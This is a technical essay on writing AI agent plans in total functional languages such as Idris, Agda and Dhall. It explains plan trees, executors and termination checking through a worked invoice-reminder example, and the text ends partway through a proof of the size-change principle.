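# Total functional programming languages as formats for AI agent plans

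## What is a total language, and why write an agent's plan in one?

In total functional programming, every function returns a result for every input in finite time. A total language has a compiler that accepts a program only if it can establish that no input will make the program crash or run forever. (Programs meant to run forever, such as servers, must instead produce each next step in finite time.) Logicians developed the first such languages. Per Martin-Löf's 1973 type theory, a foundation for mathematics that is also a programming language, is total, and in the 1990s the computer scientist David Turner argued that everyday programming should be total too. People now use total languages to write configuration files and machine-checked proofs, and could also use them to write plans for AI agents.

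An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act. It acts through tool calls, which are requests to the outside world, such as reading a record or sending an email, that return an answer. Many agents choose these calls one at a time, reading each answer before picking the next call. An agent can instead write the whole plan first, as a program. This agent plan fixes which tool calls will happen and under what conditions, and separate software, called the executor, makes the calls and feeds the answers back into the plan. Because no calls are made while the agent is writing the plan, a person can read it or another program can analyse it, and either can reject it before it runs.

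An agent that handles a firm's unpaid invoices might plan to list the open invoices, send a reminder for each one more than 30 days overdue, and then write a summary. The plan makes one tool call to the billing system, one to the mail server for each reminder, and one to store the summary. Between calls, it does ordinary computation, such as comparing dates and adding up amounts.

Even this small plan can fail without any bad intent. If the twelfth invoice has no due date and the plan doesn't handle that case, the program crashes with some reminders already sent and no summary. The agent might also have written the second step as "while any invoice is overdue, send reminders". Sending a reminder doesn't settle the invoice, so the loop may keep mailing the same customers until somebody stops it.

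Functional programming has long separated the plan from its executor. In the language Idris, a program that reads from the keyboard or writes to a file has a type called IO. The *Types and Functions* chapter of the Idris manual explains a value of this type as a description of operations, which the run-time system then executes externally. One example prints a question, waits for the user to type a name, and prints a greeting that includes the name. A similar program that used a billing system instead of the keyboard would be a small agent plan.

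### Total and partial functions

In an ordinary language, evaluating an expression of type T doesn't always produce a value of type T. According to Agda's documentation, the program may also run forever or raise an exception because some function had no case for its input. In a total language, evaluation always ends with a value of type T. A total function therefore returns a value of the promised type for every input in finite time, while a partial function fails to do so for at least one input.

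The most common partial function in textbooks returns the first element of a list and fails when the list is empty. The equivalent in the invoice plan would be a function that looks up a customer's email address and handles "address found" but not "no address on file". Both functions lack what programmers call coverage, which means having a case for every possible input. A compiler can check coverage by going through the cases. Idris rejects such functions by default, with an error message that names the missing case.

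Going through the cases is possible because of how these languages build their data. An inductive type is a type whose values arise in finitely many steps from a few constructors. A natural number is either zero or the successor of another natural number. A list is either empty, written `[]`, or an element placed in front of another list, written `x :: xs`. A function can take such a value apart by pattern matching, which means giving one equation for each constructor, and it can use recursion, which means calling itself. The function that picks out the late invoices needs both:

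```
overdue : List Invoice -> List Invoice
overdue [] = []
overdue (inv :: rest) =
  if daysLate inv > 30 then inv :: overdue rest
                       else overdue rest
```

The first line gives the type of the function, which takes a list of invoices and returns a list of invoices. The second line covers the empty list. The remaining lines cover a list with at least one invoice. The function keeps the first invoice if it is more than 30 days late, drops it otherwise, and treats the rest of the list the same way. Given three invoices that are 45, 12 and 31 days late, the function keeps the first, drops the second, keeps the third, then reaches the empty list and stops with two invoices.

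It always stops, for the reason that Agda's *Termination Checking* gives for addition on natural numbers. Every recursive call receives a piece of the original argument with one constructor fewer, and a value built in finitely many steps has only finitely many constructors to remove. A totality checker, the part of the compiler that looks for such reasons, finds this one automatically.

### Turner's argument

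Turner wanted programs to be easier to reason about, which is a less obvious motive than avoiding crashes but matters more to anyone who has to read a program and decide what it will do. Functional programmers write definitions that look like equations, and much of the appeal is being able to reason with them as equations. Turner (1995) complained in *Elementary Strong Functional Programming* that this was not quite possible in any functional language then in use. If `e` is an expression for a natural number, a reader would like to assume that `e - e = 0`, but can't in Haskell or Miranda (which Turner designed) because evaluating `e` might never finish.

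His paper of 2004, Turner, in *Total Functional Programming*, has a sharper example, which The Universe of Discourse's *Representing ordinal numbers in the computer and elsewhere* (2008), a blog post, retells. Define a function on integers by

`loop n = 1 + loop n`

An ordinary functional language accepts the definition `loop n = 1 + loop n`. If we treat it as an equation, subtracting `loop n` from both sides gives 0 = 1.

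The subtraction is the faulty step. It is valid for integers, but `loop n` calls itself forever and never produces an integer. Theorists write ⊥ (pronounced "bottom") for the result of a computation that never delivers one, and treat it as an extra member of every type. Adding 1 to ⊥ gives ⊥, and so does adding 0. The two sums are equal even though 1 and 0 are not, so we cannot cancel ⊥ from an equation. A reader of Haskell must therefore prove that a term is not ⊥ before subtracting it from both sides. In a total language the compiler rejects `loop` and no type contains ⊥, so the ordinary rules of algebra hold without that proof.

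A reviewer of the invoice plan might want to know that it cannot send more reminders than there are open invoices. This comes down to showing that `overdue` never returns a longer list than it received, and the proof is by induction, with one step per constructor. For the empty list, both lengths are zero. For a longer list, if the claim holds for `rest`, it holds for the whole list too, because the function adds at most one invoice to the result and the input is exactly one longer than `rest`. In a language with ⊥, the proof must also handle a list whose computation never finishes and a call to `daysLate` that never returns.

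Turner also pointed out that in a language with ⊥, even the logical "and" has four versions, which differ in what happens when the left or right side fails to terminate. Without ⊥ there is only one, and the order in which the computer evaluates its two sides cannot change the answer. One small drawback of totality is that division by zero has to return a value, because all basic operations must be total. Turner proposed 0 / 0 = 0. A summary that reports the average overdue amount would then show zero in a month with no overdue invoices, which may not be what the accountant wants.

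Unrestricted recursion does more damage in languages where a type can express a proposition and a program of that type counts as a proof of it. The documentation of Arend, a proof assistant, gives the example of a natural number defined, much like `loop`, as its own successor. One could derive a contradiction from this definition. Idris' *Theorem Proving* gives an even shorter example, in which a "proof" of an impossible statement consists only of a reference to itself. A system that accepts one such definition can prove anything, so its proofs are worthless.

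### Why a checker must reject some good programs

No totality checker can accept every total program and reject all others. *Church's Thesis and Functional Programming* (Turner, 2006) gives the core of the proof in a one-line footnote.

Spelled out, it runs as follows. Suppose that a perfect checker existed for programs that take a natural number and return one. Go through all possible program texts, shortest first, and keep the ones that the checker approves. Call the functions they compute h(0), h(1), h(2) and so on. This list would contain every total function from numbers to numbers that any program can compute. Now define a new function:

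f(n) = h(n)(n) + 1

Let f(n) be the result of running the nth program in the list on the input n, plus one. Every program in the list halts on every input, so f does too. Hence f must also be in the list, at some place k. Then f(k) is h(k)(k), but by definition it is also h(k)(k) + 1. No number equals itself plus one, so the perfect checker cannot exist.

A real checker therefore has to get some programs wrong, and a safe one does so by rejecting some that would terminate. It approves only programs that it can show will terminate. Because a rejected program may still terminate, Idris reports a definition that fails the check as "possibly not terminating". The manual's example is quicksort, which sorts a list by taking the first element, splitting the others into those smaller than it and the rest, and sorting the two parts separately. Both parts are always shorter than the original list,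 so quicksort always terminates. The Idris checker cannot establish this, because a filtering function produces the parts and nothing in the program text shows that filtering never lengthens a list.

The same diagonal argument limits every total language, no matter how good its checker is. One can list the programs that a total language accepts, so there is always some function f that ends on every input but has no program in the language. Turner's most natural example is the language's own interpreter. He described a choice between security, where all programs are known to end, and universality, where one can write every terminating program but also programs that hang. The field chose universality at its beginning, and he thought it was time to reconsider.

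Turner estimates that around 80 percent of the algorithms programmers ordinarily write already have the simple recursive shape his rules require, though this is his impression from his own examples, not a measurement. In *Turing-Completeness Totally Free*, McBride objects to calling the restriction to total functions a sacrifice at all. On his view, a programmer who gives a function a type in a total language promises that it will return a result, and general recursion only spares the programmer from making that promise. A programmer who can't keep it can state a weaker one in the type. This seems the right view for someone reviewing a plan, since a plan openly marked as one that may not finish is easier to judge than one that leaves the possibility unmentioned.

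### Agda, Idris and Dhall

Agda, a proof assistant and programming language from Chalmers University in Sweden, extends Martin-Löf's type theory. It has dependent types (types that can mention values, such as "a list of exactly n items"). Every definition must pass the totality checker unless the programmer asks for an exemption.

Idris also has dependent types, but its designers meant it for general-purpose programming and for compiling to efficient code. It requires coverage by default, but termination only where the programmer asks for it. The programmer can do so for a single function with the keyword `total`, for the rest of a file with a directive, or for everything with a compiler flag. According to the manual, Idris 2, the newer version, does not yet implement all of these settings.

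Dhall is much smaller. Its author announced it on the blog Haskell for All (2016) as a language for configuration files, which hold a program's settings. The author wanted to answer people who object to programmable logic in such files. Dhall has functions but no recursion, and evaluation always halts. In July 2026, the *dhall* package listing on Stackage still described it as "guaranteed to terminate".

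### What a reviewer hopes to gain

Before an agent's plan sends its first email, the person approving it wants to rule out a crash on the twelfth invoice or a loop that emails customers forever. Testing can't fully rule these out, because a test run covers only the invoices in the system that day. A totality check covers every list of invoices the type allows, including the empty list.

A total language can also shorten what the reviewer has to read, because the compiler can reduce any expression to its normal form, which is what remains once it has computed everything it can. The Dhall announcement demonstrates this on a deliberately obfuscated file full of helper functions, some of them fetched from the web. The compiler reduces the file to a record with two entries: a count of five characters, and the name and occupation of one of them. Dhall can do this even to a function that hasn't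 been given its argument, so a reviewer can simplify a plan before all its inputs are known. With invoices, though, nobody knows how long the list is until the billing system responds, so the step that goes through it has to stay in the plan. Evaluation can also be very slow even though it is guaranteed to finish. According to the same announcement, a Dhall file can take longer than the age of the universe to evaluate.

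A reviewer can usually assume that a colleague wrote code in good faith and with some competence, but can't assume the same of an agent's plan. According to its project page, Dhall aims to evaluate even malicious users' code safely, and any failure to do so is a bug in the language's specification. A reviewer who could rely on that might evaluate and simplify a stranger's plan without first having to trust it, though the executor would still have to send the reminders.

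## What would a totality check guarantee about a plan that calls tools?

A total function takes a value, computes, and returns another value. It does nothing else, whereas the invoice plan has to send emails.

If we ignored this difference and gave the plan a function `sendReminder : Invoice -> Bool` that emailed the customer while computing its result, the ordinary rules of algebra would stop working. The order of evaluation, which doesn't matter in a total language, would determine which customer is emailed first, and the expression `sendReminder inv == sendReminder inv` might send one email or two. A totality checker also couldn't establish that `sendReminder` returns, because that depends on the mail server, which isn't in the program text.

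### Describing an action and performing it

The standard solution is to separate the plan from its executor, as Idris does with its `IO` type. *Interactive programs*, a chapter of Manning's Idris textbook, distinguishes evaluation, which only computes the description of an action, from execution, which carries it out.

In Idris, evaluating an `IO` action does not execute it. The expression `putStrLn "Hello World!"` has the type `IO ()`. According to Idris Community's *Pure Side Effects?*, a tutorial chapter, evaluating it at the Idris prompt displays `MkIO (prim__putStr "Hello World!")`, a value that stands for printing the greeting. The greeting appears only if the user executes that value with a separate command or compiles it as the main program.

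The same tutorial builds a list of three such values. The first is called `launchMissiles`, and each of the other two asks for the user's name and greets them. A function then drops the first value and chains the rest together. The resulting program asks for a name twice and launches nothing when the user executes it, because a description has no effect until somebody hands it to the run-time system. A reviewer can likewise build, copy, rearrange and throw away plans without sending any email.

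*Interactive Programs in Dependent Type Theory*, by Hancock and Setzer, shows how to write such descriptions in a total language. Making input and output a new primitive of type theory would have meant extending many existing proofs about the theory, so Hancock and Setzer defined the descriptions as an ordinary data type inside the language. They added only an operation called `execute`, which sits outside the language, next to the existing operation that displays an expression's normal form. In an agent system, the executor corresponds to `execute`.

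### The plan tree

Hancock and Setzer start from a set of commands and, for each command, the type of its possible responses. A command to read a line of text returns a string. A command to write a line returns a bare acknowledgement or, in a variant they suggest, either "success" or "fail".

A program then either has finished with a result or consists of a command and a function that maps each possible response to the rest of the program. This makes the program a tree, where each command is a node with one branch for each possible response and each result is a leaf. When the commands are an agent's tool calls, the tree is a plan tree.

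Their first example is a login program. It writes "Password (root):", reads a string and compares it with "Wurzel", the German word for "root". If the strings match, the program ends with success. Otherwise it writes "Login incorrect" and ends with failure. The node that reads the password has infinitely many branches, one for each possible string, but no run performs more than three commands.

For the invoice plan, we first need the tools and their answers. In Idris:

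```
data Tool : Type where
  ListOpen : Tool
  Remind   : Invoice -> Tool
  Store    : String -> Tool

Answer : Tool -> Type
Answer ListOpen     = List Invoice
Answer (Remind inv) = Bool
Answer (Store text) = ()
```

`ListOpen` requests the open invoices from the billing system and receives them as a list. `Remind inv` submits a reminder for the invoice `inv` to the mail server, and receives `True` if the server accepts it and `False` otherwise. `Store text` saves the summary and receives `()`, a value that carries no information. `Answer` is a function that returns a type, which Idris allows because it has dependent types.

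The plan tree itself takes three lines:

```
data Plan : Type -> Type where
  Done : a -> Plan a
  Call : (tool : Tool) -> (Answer tool -> Plan a) -> Plan a
```

A value of type `Plan a` is a plan that ends with a result of type `a`. `Done` makes a leaf, and `Call` makes a node from a tool call and a function from the tool's answer to the rest of the plan. McBride defines nearly the same type in Agda and calls its values request-response trees.

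Now we can write the plan, using `overdue`, the function that keeps the invoices more than 30 days late:

```
remindAll : List Invoice -> Nat -> Plan Nat
remindAll [] sent =
  Call (Store ("Reminders sent: " ++ show sent))
       (\_ => Done sent)
remindAll (inv :: rest) sent =
  Call (Remind inv)
       (\ok => remindAll rest (if ok then sent + 1 else sent))

invoicePlan : Plan Nat
invoicePlan =
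  Call ListOpen (\invs => remindAll (overdue invs) 0)
```

`\ok => ...` is a function whose argument is named `ok`. `remindAll` works through the overdue invoices, counts the reminders that the mail server accepts, and stores the count at the end.

To run the plan, the executor evaluates it just far enough to see whether it starts with `Done` or `Call`. At `Done` it stops and returns the result. At `Call tool next` it makes the tool call, waits for the answer, applies the function `next` to that answer, and starts again with the plan that comes out. Suppose the billing system returns invoices A, B and C, which are 45, 12 and 31 days late, and the mail server refuses the message about C:

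| Tool call | Answer | What the plan computes next |
|---|---|---|
| `ListOpen` | A, B, C | `overdue` drops B |
| `Remind A` | `True` | the count rises to 1 |
| `Remind C` | `False` | the count stays at 1 |
| `Store "Reminders sent: 1"` | `()` | the plan ends with the result 1 |

Everything in the right-hand column is the work of total functions, and everything in the left-hand column is the work of the executor.

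Some recent agent systems divide the work in a similar way. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), the language model assembles a plan from a few functions, such as `return`, which ends with a result, and `bind`, which uses the result of one plan to choose the next. The plan doesn't run until another function, `performIO`, executes it. *SPA* (2026) has the model write its plan in JSON, a text format for structured data, so that a checker can judge the plan without running it. SPA forbids arbitrary computation in conditions and tool arguments, which limits what a plan can express but lets a reviewer read every step as data. By contrast, nobody can print all of `invoicePlan` as a tree, because its first node has a branch for every possible list of invoices.

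A plan without branching is simpler still. *Actions You Can Handle* (Hill, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2021) represents plans in Agda as lists of actions, which amount to plan trees with one branch at every node.

### Why every run ends

Every run of every plan tree ends after finitely many tool calls. The proof is by induction on the tree, with one case for each constructor.

A plan of the form `Done x` makes no tool calls, so the claim holds for it.

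Now take a plan of the form `Call tool next`, and assume the claim holds for `next answer`, whatever the answer is. A run of the plan makes one tool call, receives an answer, and continues as a run of `next answer`. By assumption, the rest of the run makes a finite number of calls, m, so the whole run makes 1 + m calls, which is also finite.

The induction works only if `next answer` is a smaller tree than `Call tool next`. With lists this is easy to see, since `rest` is literally a piece of `inv :: rest`. Here `next` is a function, and the trees it returns may not appear anywhere in the program text. Abel and Altenkirch, in *A Predicative Analysis of Structural Recursion*, justify the comparison with an idea from set theory, where a function is the set of all its argument-result pairs. Each result is then a component of the function, and the function is a component of the tree. They write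 this as

f a ≤ f < Lim f

where `Lim` is a constructor that takes a function, as `Call` does. They then prove that no value in their language can start an endless chain of ever smaller values. A message in the mailing-list thread *Statement of structural induction* gives a more informal reason: nobody can construct a tree that contains itself, so whatever the function returns must be smaller than the tree it came from.

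This depends on a rule that a plan may contain functions that return plans, but not functions that take plans as arguments. Under the same rule, Turner bans the type `data silly = Silly (silly -> nat)`, which would let non-terminating computations back into the language. `Plan` satisfies the rule because in `Answer tool -> Plan a` the plan appears to the right of the arrow. It would break the rule if we added a tool that asks a second agent for advice and receives a `Plan` as its answer, because `Plan` would then also appear to the left.

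We can also write the proof as a program:

```
calls : ((tool : Tool) -> Answer tool) -> Plan a -> List Tool
calls reply (Done _) = []
calls reply (Call tool next) =
  tool :: calls reply (next (reply tool))
```

The argument `reply` stands in for the outside world by giving each tool call a made-up answer of the right type. The function `calls` returns a list of all the tool calls the plan would make if it received those answers. Its recursive call is on `next (reply tool)`. According to *TerminationChecker*, an old wiki page about Agda's checker, if a function is smaller than the original argument, then so is anything it returns. The definition of `calls` therefore passes the termination check, and the list it returns must be finite.

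A reviewer could use `calls` to rehearse a plan. *Domain Theory Meets Interaction Trees in Rocq* (2026) mentions this as an advantage of such descriptions, because the same program can run with a real interpreter or mock handlers. For the invoice plan, the reviewer might supply an empty list, or a mail server that refuses everything, and see what the plan would do. This simple `reply` always gives the same answer to the same call, but a more realistic one would also have to remember earlier calls.

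The check rejects the plan that keeps sending reminders while any invoice is overdue. As a plan tree, it would look like this:

```
nag : Plan ()
nag = Call ListOpen (\invs => case overdue invs of
        []         => Done ()
        (inv :: _) => Call (Remind inv) (\_ => nag))
```

`nag` calls itself and has no argument that could get smaller, so Idris reports it as possibly not terminating. Hancock and Setzer define a general loop of this kind, `repeat`, and note that its definition needs unrestricted recursion and can produce trees with endless paths. The agent could rewrite `nag` to stop after five rounds. A plan that should run forever, as a server does, needs a different type, and Manning's *Idris and the real world* explains that such programs can be total too.

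### What the proof assumes about the outside world

The totality proof assumes that every tool call returns. According to its documentation, the receive function in a Haskell networking library on Hackage may block until a message arrives. If no message arrives, a plan that calls this function waits forever, even though it has made only finitely many calls.

An executor can avoid this by giving up after, say, 30 seconds, but it then needs an answer to return to the plan, and the tool's answer type should include one. If `Answer (Remind inv)` had a third value for "no reply", the coverage check would require the plan to handle it. It is less clear how the plan should handle it, since the email may or may not have been sent. The Haskell library warns that after an error in one of its sending functions, there is no way to determine how much data, if any, was sent. A plan that retries may send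 the same reminder twice.

Each answer must also have its declared type. The billing system probably returns text, which the executor has to turn into a `List Invoice`. Suppose the type requires every invoice to have a due date, but the twelfth invoice has none. The executor can't build a correct value, so it has to stop without sending reminders or producing a summary. The plan is still total, because the crash happens in the executor. To prevent the crash, the programmer has to declare that the due date may be missing. The compiler then rejects any version of `daysLate` that doesn't handle a missing date. How useful a totality check is therefore depends on how accurate the answer types are.

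Finally, the executor has to follow the plan. It must make each call once, pass on the answer it received, and stop at `Done`. An executor that retries every failed call until it succeeds can turn a finite plan into an endless run.

A single call to `Remind` might look up an address, fill in a template, send the message and log it. Hancock and Setzer describe an operation, `redirect`, that replaces each command in a program with a program of more basic commands. If the original plan and all the replacements are plan trees, so is the result, by the same induction as before. We could then drop the assumption that `Remind` returns and assume only that the basic calls do. Some assumption always remains, because the basic calls depend on something the plan doesn't control, such as a mail server or a disk. If `Remind` starts another AI agent that chooses its actions as it goes, everything that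 agent does is still one call in the proof.

### How many calls can a plan make?

A guarantee that every run ends doesn't limit how long a run can be. For example, a plan might ask the billing system for the number of open invoices, n, and then send n reminders, making n + 1 tool calls. A run with n = 1,000 would exceed a limit of 1,000 calls, and any other fixed limit fails for a large enough n.

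The tree for this plan has one branch for every natural number, and the branch for n is n calls deep. It has infinitely many nodes but no infinite path. The height of such a tree can be measured with ordinals, which continue the counting numbers past infinity. A leaf has height 0, and the height of every other node is the smallest ordinal larger than the heights of all the trees below it. The branch for the answer n has height n, so the height of the whole tree is the smallest ordinal larger than every natural number, which is called ω (omega). When the answer arrives, the height of the remaining tree drops from ω to n, and then by one with each reminder until it reaches 0. A decreasing sequence of ordinals can't go on forever, which gives another proof that the run ends.

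If every tool has only finitely many possible answers, there is a maximum number of calls, and a program can compute it:

maxCalls(Done x) = 0

maxCalls(Call tool next) = 1 + the largest value of maxCalls(next answer) over all possible answers

The same induction shows that the maximum exists. Each branch has its own maximum, and a finite collection of numbers has a largest member. With infinitely many branches there may be no overall maximum, as when the branches have depths 0, 1, 2 and so on.

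*Higher-order recursion, an example with finite branching trees*, a worked example for the proof assistant Rocq, contains a very similar function. It takes a tree with finitely many branches at each node and a number at each leaf, and returns the largest number. A function that counts tool calls would only need to put 0 at each leaf and add one at each node.

The computation can be slow because it has to visit every branch. A plan that makes 30 calls in a row, each with a yes-or-no answer, has 2³⁰ paths, or more than a billion.

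`invoicePlan` has no maximum number of calls before it starts, because the list of open invoices can have any length. Once the list arrives, the only calls left are `Remind`, which has two possible answers, and `Store`, which has one. If 212 invoices are overdue, exactly 213 calls remain. An executor could then pause and ask a person to approve the 212 reminders before it sends the first. The firm could also declare that `ListOpen` returns at most 500 invoices, which would limit the plan to 502 calls.

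A cruder method, which works for plans in any language, is for the executor to stop a plan after 1,000 calls. This needs no checker, and it seems worth doing even for total plans, since a total plan may still make a million calls. But the limit may stop a plan halfway through the list, with some customers reminded, others not, and no summary, whereas the totality check rejects `nag` before it has sent anything.

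### What else the check establishes

Besides coverage and termination, Idris requires that a total function's data types obey the restriction on arrows described above, and that the function calls only total functions. The last condition extends the guarantee to every helper function that a plan uses.

One is that, after each tool call, the plan says what to do for every answer that the tool's type allows.

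The plan's own computation can't crash either. Division by zero can be given a conventional value, such as 0 / 0 = 0, but the first element of an empty list has no such value. Turner suggests two solutions for this case. The function can return either an element or a value that means "nothing there", or it can take an extra argument to return when the list is empty. Either way, whoever writes the plan has to decide in advance what should happen. This guarantee covers only the plan, so a tool or the executor may still crash.

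A reviewer can also reason about whole plans with equations. Hancock and Setzer define an operation that runs one plan and passes its result to the next, and they show that it obeys three laws:

- Ending immediately with the result `a` and then continuing with the plan `q` is the same as running `q a`.
- Running a plan and then simply returning its result is the same as running the plan.
- When three plans run one after another, it makes no difference whether we group the first two or the last two.

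These laws let a reviewer split a long plan into named parts, or put the parts back together, without changing which tool calls it makes. They don't let the reviewer swap two tool calls or merge two identical ones. A plan that lists the open invoices twice is a different tree from one that lists them once, and it should be, because a customer may pay between the two calls.

Totality also matters for any proof that comes with the plan. A missing case, like a non-terminating definition, can make it possible to "prove" something impossible. Another example in the Idris manual defines a function that returns the first element of a list but omits the case for the empty list, then applies it to an empty list whose element type has no values. The result has the type of a proof, although no such proof exists. If an agent submits a plan with a proof that no customer receives two reminders, a missing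 case in a single function may make that proof worthless. When everything in the proof is total, the reviewer can rely on it, provided that the checker has no relevant bug and the agent used no escape hatch, a feature that exempts a definition from the check.

### Why a total function of type `IO` may still wait forever

In Idris, an agent could write its plan as an ordinary program of type `IO`, marked as total, instead of as a plan tree, but the "total" label would then be easy to misread.

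Idris' *Prelude.IO*, the library file that defines basic input and output, opens with a directive that requires every function in the file to be total. One of them is `getLine`, which reads a line from the keyboard. A program that executes `getLine` waits forever if nobody types anything. `getLine` is still total because it only describes reading a line, and evaluating that description finishes immediately. A function written in C does the actual reading, and the Idris Community tutorial explains that Idris has no information at compile time about how such foreign functions work.

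Idris2Doc's *System.Posix.Socket.Prim* also marks network operations as total, including `accept`, which accepts an incoming connection, and `recv`, which reads data from one. An agent's plan could call either of them, pass the check, and then wait forever for a connection or data.

The plan tree also relies on its tools to return, but it has the advantage that other programs can examine it. A value of type `IO` may have arbitrary side effects when executed, and a reviewer has no general way to list them beforehand. In contrast, functions such as `calls` can go through a plan tree's nodes one by one. The type `Tool` has only three constructors, so no value of type `Plan` can ask the executor to delete a file.

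That last restriction comes from the type, and it would hold in a language without a totality checker too. The same is true of many other benefits people hope to get from total languages. *Why Dhall advertises the absence of Turing-completeness (2020)* concedes that guaranteed termination provides little safety by itself. It says that people who ask for it in a configuration language usually want files that don't crash, have no arbitrary side effects and aren't needlessly hard to follow, none of which strictly requires totality. The post still defends the label because a language has to meet other requirements to earn it, such as banning arbitrary side effects and leaving no escape hatches in its type system. This seems about right for agent plans. A short list of tools probably protects the firm's customers more than a termination proof does, and the proof is useful mainly when a plan contains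 a loop.

A plan can pass the check and still run for a long time or do the wrong thing. Each step may take arbitrarily long to compute, as any total function may (Idris Community tutorial). If the agent writes `<` instead of `>` in `overdue`, the plan will still pass the check, but it will email customers who are less than 30 days late instead of those who are more than 30 days late. *Soteria* (2026) describes an incorrect plan that cancels a flight booking after at most three tool calls but skips the `No-Flown` check that the rules require. To catch mistakes like these, someone has to specify separately what the plan should achieve and what it must never do.

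## How does a compiler decide that a recursive function always ends?

A compiler checks the program text, because it can't try a plan on every possible list of invoices. It finds each place where a function calls itself and compares the arguments of that call with the arguments the function received. The function passes if these comparisons show that the arguments shrink in a way that rules out an endless chain of calls. Stronger checkers can detect more kinds of shrinking.

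### From primitive recursion to lexicographic descent

The strictest rule, primitive recursion, requires every recursive call to remove exactly one constructor from the same argument. `overdue` and `remindAll` satisfy this rule because each processes the first invoice and then calls itself on the rest.

Structural recursion lets the call receive any strict part of the argument, however deep inside it that part lies. Suppose the firm wants to put two neighbouring invoices for the same customer into one email:

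```
pairUp : List Invoice -> List (List Invoice)
pairUp [] = []
pairUp [a] = [[a]]
pairUp (a :: b :: rest) =
  if sameCustomer a b then [a, b] :: pairUp rest
                      else [a] :: pairUp (b :: rest)
```

One recursive call takes `rest`, which skips two invoices, and the other takes `b :: rest`, which skips one. Both arguments are strict parts of `a :: b :: rest`, so the function passes the termination check.

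Comparing arguments is harder when a recursive call builds a new value. Abel and Altenkirch's checker, foetus, rejects a function that adds up a list of numbers by repeatedly taking one off the first number. The function receives `S n :: l`, where `S n` is the successor of `n`, and calls itself on `n :: l`, which is smaller but isn't a part of the original list. Newer checkers handle some of these cases. According to *Pragmas*, a manual page on compiler settings, Idris 2 looks underneath matching constructors, to a default depth of five, so it treats `Just xs` as smaller than `Just (x :: xs)`.

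Some plans need two arguments to explain why they stop. This one tries each reminder up to three times:

```
retry : List Invoice -> Nat -> Plan ()
retry [] _ = Done ()
retry (inv :: rest) Z = retry rest 3
retry (inv :: rest) (S k) =
  Call (Remind inv) (\ok =>
    if ok then retry rest 3 else retry (inv :: rest) k)
```

The number is the count of attempts left for the first invoice. After a refusal, the list stays the same and the number falls. After a success, or when no attempts remain, the list gets shorter and the number resets to 3. Neither argument shrinks in every call, but `retry` still ends because the number can fall only finitely many times before the list has to shrink, and the list can shrink only finitely many times.

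This is called lexicographic descent, after dictionary order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. Agda's manual illustrates it with the Ackermann function, a standard example from logic.

The checker has to find a suitable order of the arguments by itself. Abel and Altenkirch give a simple procedure for this. The checker picks an argument that shrinks in at least one call and never grows or changes in an unknown way. It then sets aside the calls in which that argument shrinks, and repeats the step with the remaining calls and arguments. For `retry`, it picks the list first, which leaves only the call after a refusal. The number shrinks in that call, so the search succeeds.

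### Two queues

The checkers in Agda and Idris 2 use a more general test that doesn't need to find an order. Lee, Jones and Ben-Amram, in *The Size-Change Principle for Program Termination* (2001), start from the observation that a program must end if every infinite sequence of calls would make some value shrink infinitely often, because a value built in finitely many steps can shrink only finitely many times. One of their reasons for studying termination was the need to check programs that are machine-generated or come from an untrustworthy source, a description that fits agent plans well.

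Take a plan that sends reminders from an urgent queue and a normal queue:

```
drain : List Invoice -> List Invoice -> Plan ()
drain [] [] = Done ()
drain (u :: us) ns = Call (Remind u) (\_ => drain us ns)
drain [] (n :: ns) = Call (Remind n) (\_ => drain [] ns)
```

Each recursive call shortens one queue and leaves the other unchanged. A checker that requires the same argument to shrink in every call rejects `drain`, because the urgent queue doesn't shrink in the last line and the normal queue doesn't shrink in the line before it. Jacques (2026) builds such a checker in the thesis *Termination Checking in Agda-Core* and demonstrates the problem using a function on two natural numbers whose calls follow the same pattern.

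Size-change analysis begins with a call graph, which has a node for each function and an arrow for each call in the program text. For `drain`, this is one node with two arrows that lead back to it. Each arrow carries a matrix that relates the old arguments to the new ones, with three possible entries:

- `<` (smaller) means that the new argument is a strict part of the old one.
- `=` (equal) means that the new argument is the same as the old one, or at least no larger.
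- `?` (unknown) means that the checker has found no such relation.

The call that takes an urgent invoice has this matrix, which we can call U:

```
               new urgent   new normal
old urgent         <            ?
old normal         ?            =
```

The call that takes a normal invoice has the matrix N:

```
               new urgent   new normal
old urgent         =            ?
old normal         ?            <
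```

The checker next combines two calls in a row by tracing each route from an old argument, through an argument of the middle call, to a new argument. If either step is `?`, the result is `?`. If both steps are known and at least one is `<`, the result is `<`. Two `=` steps give `=`. When several routes connect the same two arguments, the checker keeps the strongest result. This is matrix multiplication with these rules in place of multiplying and adding numbers.

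Suppose the plan takes an urgent invoice and then a normal one. The urgent queue shrinks in the first call (`<`) and stays the same in the second (`=`), so it is smaller overall. The normal queue first stays the same and then shrinks, so it is smaller too. The routes that cross from one queue to the other all contain a `?`. The composition U × N is therefore

```
               new urgent   new normal
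old urgent         <            ?
old normal         ?            <
```

N × U gives the same matrix, which we can call B because both queues have shrunk. Composing these matrices further gives no new ones. U × U is U, because `<` followed by `<` is `<` and `=` followed by `=` is `=`. N × N is N for the same reason, and B composed with any of the three matrices is B. So these three matrices describe every chain of calls, however long.

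The checker accepts a function if every idempotent matrix that leads from the function back to itself has at least one `<` on its diagonal. A matrix is idempotent if composing it with itself leaves it unchanged, and the diagonal compares each argument with its own later value. U, N and B are all idempotent. U has a `<` for the urgent queue, N has one for the normal queue, and B has two, so the checker accepts `drain`.

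The checker ignores that `drain` always empties the urgent queue first. It considers every sequence of arrows in the call graph, including sequences that no run can follow. This keeps the test safe, but the checker may reject a function that ends only because a condition in the program prevents the bad sequence.

### Why looking at single calls isn't enough

It might seem sufficient to require that every call shrinks something. A small change to the two-queue plan shows why it isn't:

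```
bounce : List Invoice -> List Invoice -> Plan ()
bounce [] [] = Done ()
bounce (u :: us) ns =
  Call (Remind u) (\ok =>
    if ok then bounce us ns else bounce us (u :: ns))
bounce [] (n :: ns) = bounce [n] ns
```

If the mail server rejects an urgent reminder, the plan moves the invoice to the normal queue. Once the urgent queue is empty, the plan moves the next invoice from the normal queue to the urgent one. Every recursive call takes an invoice out of one of the queues, but if the server keeps rejecting the reminder for one invoice, that invoice moves between the queues forever.

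The matrix for the call after a refusal has a `<` for the urgent queue and `?` everywhere else, since the normal queue has grown. The matrix for the call that promotes an invoice has a `<` for the normal queue and `?` everywhere else. Each matrix is idempotent and has a `<` on its diagonal, so each would pass by itself. When we compose them, every path includes a `?`, so the result is all `?`. That matrix is also idempotent but has no `<` on its diagonal, so the checker rejects `bounce`.

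Lee and colleagues use Ramsey's theorem, a result from combinatorics, to prove that it is enough to look at idempotent matrices. They start by supposing that a function passes the test but has an infinite run.

1. For any two moments in the run, compose the matrices of all the calls between them. A function of two arguments has only 3⁴ = 81 possible matrices, so the same ones must keep turning up.
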